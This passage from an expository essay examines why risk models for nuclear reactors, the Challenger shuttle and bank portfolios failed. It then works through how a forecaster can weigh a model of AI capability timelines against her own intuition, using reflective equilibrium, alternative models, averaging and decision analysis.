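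The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with "prophetically identifying" the weaknesses behind the accident and describes its credibility as restored. The study deserves credit for its ranking of causes, but the accident did not confirm its probabilities. American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melting in that time was only 2%, so either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low.

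The later record suggests that the study's estimate was too low, at least for the world as a whole. By 2011 commercial reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, and five had suffered major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one melt per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the cooling of three reactors, the kind of common-cause failure the panel had warned about.

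People also have to act on a list of neglected causes for it to help. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. The reactor was at low power and survived, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

### The shuttle Challenger

NASA had also tried fault trees in the 1960s, but according to Bartel it backed away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. It still needed an estimate of the risk of losing a space shuttle.

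On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely such a loss had been. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from working engineers' estimates of about 1 in 100 to management's estimates of about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

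The management figure looked like a model's output but had no proper model behind it. Feynman found that officials had largely reasoned that the shuttle had to be very reliable because it carried people. The engineers' judgement agreed better with the record of earlier rockets, for which a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for mature rockets, and that special care could bring it slightly below 1 in 100.

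Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and 0.025% if it was 1 in 100,000. The accident therefore favoured the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 by almost 900 to one. NASA flew 135 missions in all and lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68.

Managers took too much comfort from the safe return of the 24 earlier flights. Even if the true risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. To show from flights alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000, it would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

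The flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had burned partway through some of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. One ring had burned a third of the way through, which officials described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to burn at all, so any damage showed that something was happening that nobody understood.

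On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the O-rings might not seal in the below-freezing temperatures forecast for the next morning. Their managers overruled them, partly because damage had also occurred on a warm day, which made the evidence seem inconclusive. But the discussion had left out the flights without damage. When the commission investigating the disaster counted all the flights, it found damage on all four launched below about 65°F (18°C) and on only three of the 20 launched in warmer weather. The engineers' intuition was right, and a table of every flight would have supported it.

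### Bank risk models before the financial crisis

By 2007 large banks measured much of their risk with a figure called value at risk, the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on, say, 99% of days. They estimated it from recent price movements, and many of the calculations assumed that gains and losses follow something close to a normal distribution. Under that assumption, large losses become extremely rare very quickly:

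| Size of daily loss, in standard deviations | How often a bank should see one |
|---|---|
| 2 | Every two months |
| 3 | Every 3 years |
| 4 | Every 126 years |
| 5 | Every 14,000 years |
| 7 | Every 3 billion years |

In August 2007, some investment funds run by Goldman Sachs lost about 30% of their value in a week. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, a move that large would be expected less than once in 10^130 years. As with the one-in-a-billion safety report that Ord and colleagues discuss, nearly all of the real probability of such an event came from the chance that the model was wrong.

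A much smaller mistake than that figure suggests can produce an "impossible" loss. Suppose a bank uses a standard deviation of 1% for daily price changes, based on a calm period. A fall of 5% then looks like a once-in-14,000-years event. If the standard deviation rises to 2.5% in a crisis, the same fall happens about every two months. The models' data came mostly from calm years. Many funds also held similar investments, so when some sold to cover losses, prices fell and forced others to sell. Past prices could not show that the funds' own behaviour would become a cause of the losses.

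Risk models for mortgage securities had a similar fault. Rating agencies gave their top grade to securities that would lose money only if many borrowers defaulted together. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver reports that Standard & Poor's gave one class of these securities a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% defaulted.

The problem was again a common cause. Suppose a security loses money only if five borrowers all default, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a housing crash. Each borrower's chance of defaulting is 60% if there is a crash and a little over 7% if there isn't. Each borrower still has a 10% chance of defaulting overall, but the chance of a loss is now about 1 in 260.

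Intuition was not clearly better here. Most bankers thought the risk was as low as their models estimated, since American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s. Some economists warned about house prices or the risks banks were taking, but few people predicted how far the losses would spread. Roodman mentions an earlier warning from 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed even though its founders included two of the economists behind the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options.

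Goldman Sachs acted on a doubt about mortgages. Joe Nocera reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2009 that the bank's mortgage business lost money for ten days in a row in December 2006. The losses were small, but David Viniar, the chief financial officer, called a meeting. After reviewing the models and discussing how the market felt, the bank cut its exposure, and it lost much less on mortgages than some of its rivals did. Staff had compared the models with actual results every day, so their unease began with a specific mismatch. The bank's funds still suffered unexpected losses in August 2007.

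### Where the models failed and where they helped

The population equation and the bank models failed because people stopped behaving as they had when the data were collected. Parents had fewer children, lenders accepted riskier borrowers, and funds crowded into the same investments. More data from before these changes would not have helped. Another thousand years of population estimates would only have added centuries in which families grew with the food supply, and made the fit look even more convincing.

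The shuttle figure and the mortgage ratings were unreliable because the record behind them contained too few disasters. After a run of tries without a failure, the data alone can rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above roughly three divided by the number of tries. Any lower figure has to come from an argument about causes and is only as reliable as that argument. The same limit applies to AI systems that have so far caused no catastrophe. Their record is consistent with both high and low risks, so it doesn't support alarm or reassurance by itself.

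WASH-1400 helped most by making its analysts write down how an accident could happen. They found causes that experienced engineers had neglected, which were worth knowing even though their probabilities were poorly estimated. The fault trees also gave the review panel specific reasoning to criticize. NASA's managers had no such calculation for anyone to check, so people disputing their figure could only compare one person's confidence with another's.

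In all four cases, people who doubted the headline number turned out to be right, but this is weak evidence of how often doubters are right. The cases are famous because an impossible doomsday or a once-in-the-age-of-the-universe loss makes a better story than a bridge that stays up. Suppose 20 of 1,000 risk models fail badly. If all 20 failures become famous, along with five of the successes, then 80% of the famous models failed, though the true failure rate is 2%. People also forget most of the doubters who were wrong, such as those who thought a sound bridge looked too thin. Only a list compiled in advance could give a real failure rate, as with the early forecasts of human-level AI.

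## How to work through a conflict between model and intuition

A forecaster can examine the specific disagreement between her model and her intuition, even though she can't look up how often models like hers fail. Suppose her model gives a 60% chance that AI will have some dangerous capability by the end of 2030, and her gut feeling is 15%.

Her model is a variant of the toy model of AI arrival. It starts at the end of 2026 and assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The capability needs between ten times and a million times today's effective compute, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. That range spans five factors of ten. Four years of growth multiplies effective compute by 10,000, which covers three of the five, so the chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2030 is 60%.

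### Revising both sides

Philosophers face a similar problem when a principle that seems right leads to a verdict that seems wrong. Nelson Goodman proposed that people justify rules of logic and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in 1971 under the name reflective equilibrium. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people decide case by case which side to revise by asking what seems most likely to be true. A principle can give way to a judgement that people hold more firmly, and vice versa.

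According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls counted only judgements from people who are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The forecaster's 15% counts for less if she owns shares in an AI company or has just lost an argument about AI. Rawls also thought people should consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant findings from other fields, rather than settle for principles that match their first judgements. For the forecaster, this means comparing her model with other models as well as adjusting its inputs.

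Critics object that beliefs can be consistent and still false, and that the same person could reach more than one equilibrium. The forecaster could make her beliefs consistent at 15% by changing her model, or at 60% by giving up her intuition. Rawls could set this problem aside because his method did not presuppose objective moral truths. But the capability will either exist by the end of 2030 or not, so the forecaster needs evidence as well as consistency.

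The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips developed a more practical method for organisations. *A theory of requisite decision models* (Phillips, 1984) calls a model requisite when its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who have the problem build the model with a specialist. If a result makes them uneasy, they look for the reason, and may change the model or their minds. They also vary the assumptions to see what new thoughts this prompts, and stop when no new intuitions arise.

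In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips (2025) describes a British manufacturer whose board rejected any change to the design of its best-selling product for 11 months, even though the product had nearly killed a user. Phillips drew a decision tree that compared the old design with a safer one. When the managing director saw a draft, he remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added the risk of another bad launch to the new design's branch. The finished tree still favoured the new design. Board members disputed several of the numbers, and a computer in the meeting recalculated the result with their alternatives. The result would have reversed only if three of the changes were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting without agreeing on every input.

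### Changing the model until it agrees

People who use either method can end up adjusting a model until it gives the answer they already believed. In 1986 the decision analyst Max Henrion and a colleague who preferred if-then rules each built a computer system to advise on root disease in apple trees, and both interviewed the same expert, the plant pathologist Daniel Cooley. Henrion recalls in Lumina's *what to do when your model results are ridiculous* that when the rule-based system gave a different answer from Cooley's, the colleague changed or added rules until the answers matched.

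Henrion's system disagreed with Cooley too, often recommending replacing trees that he would have treated with fungicide. Henrion confirmed with Cooley that the causes, probabilities and costs in the model matched what Cooley knew, and then explained the result. Fungicide helps only if a tree has the infection and is still healthy enough to produce a profitable crop. For illustration, if a tree has an 80% chance of being infected, and an infected tree has a 25% chance of being worth saving, fungicide has a 20% chance of helping. The explanation convinced Cooley, who thought growers should consider changing their usual treatment.

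*An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems* (Henrion and Cooley, 1987) contrasts treating human reasoning as an ideal to copy with treating it as unreliable and open to improvement. If someone patches a system until it agrees with the expert, it can't correct the expert. However, Cooley's change of mind doesn't prove that Henrion's model was right. Proving it would take a trial in orchards, and Henrion, whose company sells modelling software, reports none.

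Phillips's rule for when to stop is also risky, because it depends on how people feel. Robb Wilmot, who ran the computer company ICL, used a model to explore how to invest £200 million in alternatives to mainframe computers. He changed one assumption, disliked the result, went back to the original model and tried others, until he suddenly said he knew what to do. Phillips never found out what he decided. Wilmot may have come to understand his business better or found assumptions that suited him. As safeguards, Phillips recommends including people with different views, making use of their disagreements, and having a neutral specialist run the process.

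Philosophers have a stricter safeguard, the independence constraint: a background theory can support a principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgements that already support the principle. Likewise, if the forecaster lowers the growth rate in her model because 60% feels too high, she can't cite the lower result as evidence for her feeling. She can test herself by asking whether she would have accepted the same evidence for a change that raised the result to 80%. The constraint matters most in models with many parameters. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal warns that unjustified complexity risks "smuggling in the answer you want".

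### Finding the source of the gap

The forecaster should write down the model's estimate and her own before changing anything, so that she can't later misremember her intuition as closer to the model's than it was. She could also record her gut feeling on several days. Salamon (2010), in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, warns that some people's beliefs change with whatever they last read or whoever they last talked to. If the forecaster's estimate moves between 5% and 40% in a week, she doesn't have a stable intuition to compare with the model.

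The record will also show how well each method performs, but slowly. The model's probability that the capability arrives by the end of 2030 is four times her intuitive estimate, while her intuitive probability that it doesn't is about twice the model's. She would need many such pairs of forecasts to learn which method to trust.

Next, she should check that both numbers are estimates of the same thing. If her 15% was for arrival before 2030 begins, the model's matching figure is 40%, because three years of growth cover only two of the five powers of ten. That ambiguity alone would explain 20 points of the original 45-point gap. She may also have been imagining a capability that many companies use, while the model covers only the first system to have it. Checking the units is just as important, since mismatched units seem to have produced most of Jones's surprising figure for safety spending.

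Extreme inputs can expose other faults. With no growth in effective compute, her model gives a 0% chance, as it should. But if she runs it to the end of 2032, it gives 100%, and nobody can be certain of that. This happens because she assumed that the capability can't need more than a millionfold increase. If she allows a 5% chance that it needs more than that, and a 5% chance that it needs less than a tenfold increase, the chance by the end of 2030 only falls from 60% to 59%. The fault was real, but it had almost nothing to do with the disagreement. If she had stopped when she found it, she might have rejected the 60% for no good reason.

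She should also ask whether she knows a decisive fact that the model omits, like the professor's broken leg. If she can't think of one, she can work backwards to find which inputs would make the model produce her 15%.

| Change to the original model | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Growth is fivefold a year | 36% |
| Requirement is 10 times higher | 40% |
| Both of these | 16% |
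| Growth is 2.7-fold a year | 15% |
| Requirement is 180 times higher | 15% |

In the rows with a higher requirement, both ends of the range move up by the same factor.

Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year, so 2.7-fold would be a sharp slowdown. If the forecaster expects one, she should be able to say what would cause it, such as a shortage of chips or money. The requirement is harder to judge because nobody has measured it, and a figure 180 times higher is not absurd. She could also get close to 15% by combining two more modest doubts. No member of the manufacturer's board believed all the changes needed to reverse their result, but she might well believe both of hers. If she has evidence for each change apart from her feeling about the total, she should change the model. If she finds none of these changes believable, she should raise her 15%.

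### Building a second model

Salamon recommends making predictions with several theories and data sets, because a person who is almost certain of one theory is often wrong. The forecaster's first model uses effective compute, so her second could use METR's time horizons. In May 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 3.1 hours. She could assume that the capability needs a horizon of between one working month and 100 working years, again with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon doubles every four months, about the pace that Kokotajlo described in late 2025, the chance that the capability arrives by the end of 2030 is about 81%. If it doubles every six months, the chance is about 35%. For the chance to be 15%, each doubling would have to take nearly eight months.

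This is some evidence that her intuition is too low, but the two models are not independent, because a shortage of chips would probably slow both trends and she guessed both requirements herself. A second model fitted to the same data as the first would be even weaker confirmation. titotal fitted two different curves to METR's measurements almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

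### Mixing the two estimates

If she still can't explain the gap, the forecaster can average the two numbers. With equal weights, she gets:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 15% = 37.5%

Moving ten percentage points of weight from one estimate to the other changes the answer by 4.5 points. If she has a record of similar forecasts, she should use it to set the weights. She should also check whether knowing the model's result had already moved her intuition towards it, because averaging would then count the model twice.

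Salamon advises people who face conflicting arguments to notice that they are confused and look for more information, rather than treat the arguments as votes. This is good advice when there is time, because finding out why two numbers differ is more useful than averaging them without knowing. But some decisions have deadlines, and forecasters who refuse to average may end up using whichever number they prefer.

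### Checking whether the decision changes

Sometimes the disagreement doesn't matter. Suppose the forecaster's organisation can buy a precaution that would prevent $20 million of damage if the capability arrives by the end of 2030. The precaution is worth buying if it costs less than $20 million multiplied by the probability of arrival.

| Cost | Worth buying above | Decision at 60% | Decision at 15% |
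|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | Buy | Buy |
| $8 million | 40% | Buy | Don't buy |
| $15 million | 75% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The organisation needs to settle the disagreement only if the precaution costs $8 million. At 37.5%, the average of the two estimates, the expected benefit is $7.5 million, so it would narrowly decide not to buy. Suppose it thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right, and can find out which one is before deciding. If the 60% estimate is right, it will buy the precaution and gain $4 million in expectation. If the 15% estimate is right, it will not buy. Finding out is therefore worth up to $2 million. At either of the other two costs, finding out would not change the decision, so it is worth nothing for this purpose.

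The same test works for choices about careers and projects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord says he had thought there was no time left to write another book before AI transformed the world. He now thinks that argument was weaker than he had believed, because a book takes about five years to have much effect and he puts the chance of such AI arriving within five years at only about one in five. The forecaster can do a similar calculation for a project that will pay off at the end of 2030, and only if the capability hasn't arrived by then. The chance of that is 40% according to the model and 85% according to her intuition. If the project would do three times as much good as a quick one that is sure to pay off, it is the better choice at either figure.

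### Before acting on a strange conclusion

When a calculation recommends something drastic, Salamon has further checks, because she thinks people often act worse when they follow an explicit theory than when they follow habit. One of her examples is Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who wrote a treatise on the harm done by technology and murdered people. A milder one is someone who feels "99% confident" about an election and bets their life savings on it. Most people avoid such mistakes because they rarely act on their stated beliefs. One reader objected that many of her examples involve people who put ideals above their own interests, not people who reason too much. That seems fair for some of them, but the gambler trusts a probability too much, and a forecaster could easily do the same.

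Salamon compares explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. It's safe to listen to such a friend if you know which subjects he gets wrong, so she does not conclude that people should stop reasoning. She concedes in a footnote that, according to some research, people find it hard to discount advice in this way. She still expects that keeping track of when their explicit models have led to good actions will help.

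Her other checks would help if the forecaster were considering leaving her job because of the 60%. She could look at what happened to people who made similar moves, since customs often work even when nobody can justify them well. She could also imagine the next four years in detail and notice what she actually expects to happen. If that doesn't match the model, she should ask why, then picture the model's evidence just as concretely and see whether her expectations change. If the plan fills her with dread, the goal in her calculation may not be one she really holds. She could also keep some savings and learn skills that would be useful whenever the capability arrives.

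### Acting on weak models

titotal objected to people basing life decisions on the AI 2027 timeline model. The critique advised them to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if they were mistaken. Other models also belong in such planning, including ones in which progress slows or stops.

One specialist in AI governance accepted many of titotal's technical criticisms but disagreed with this advice. Staying in the same job and saving for a normal retirement is also a bet on how AI will develop. Most people are doing nothing to prepare, so the specialist thought it odd to worry mainly about the few who might be doing too much. The specialist also thought it reasonable to save less for a few years, or to have children later, as a precaution against AI arriving soon. The argument is less convincing for children than for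 savings, because some people who wait will no longer be able to have children.

The specialist also doubted that any plan works well on every timeline, at least in AI policy. It may be best to work with the current government immediately if powerful AI is a few years away, but to spend a decade building expertise if it is thirty years away. A compromise could do poorly in both cases. The table gives made-up scores for how much good three plans would do, with the forecaster's two probabilities for early arrival.

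| Plan | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick campaign | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Slow career | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these scores, the compromise has the best worst case but never the highest expected score, whatever the probability. It suits people who mainly want to avoid disaster, but not people who want to do the most good on average. A group can do better than the compromise by dividing the work. If half its members run the campaign and half choose slow careers, they average 5.5 per person, which beats the compromise whether AI arrives early or late. Ord similarly recommends thinking about humanity's whole portfolio of work, with some projects for early arrival and others that take years to produce results. He thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for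 early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting the possibility that it comes late.

Ord also rejects two common responses to uncertainty. One is to choose the most convenient plausible date, which he compares to a mayor hearing that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, by which time only crude, last-minute measures may be possible. But even people who accept both points need some idea of how likely early arrival is, because it is hard to make a plan robust without rough probabilities, as one participant in the debate over titotal's critique pointed out.

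Another participant argued that a bad model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson wrongly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. In the 2010s, European politicians defended spending cuts with a paper linking high government debt to slow growth, until other economists found that a spreadsheet error had left five of 20 countries out of an average. These numbers did harm, or could have, because people trusted them more than they would have trusted one economist's hunch.

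If the forecaster's model is worthless and her 15% is right, averaging the two estimates would lead her organisation to pay up to $7.5 million for a precaution worth $3 million. But if the model is right and she ignores it, the organisation would refuse to pay more than $3 million for a precaution worth $12 million.
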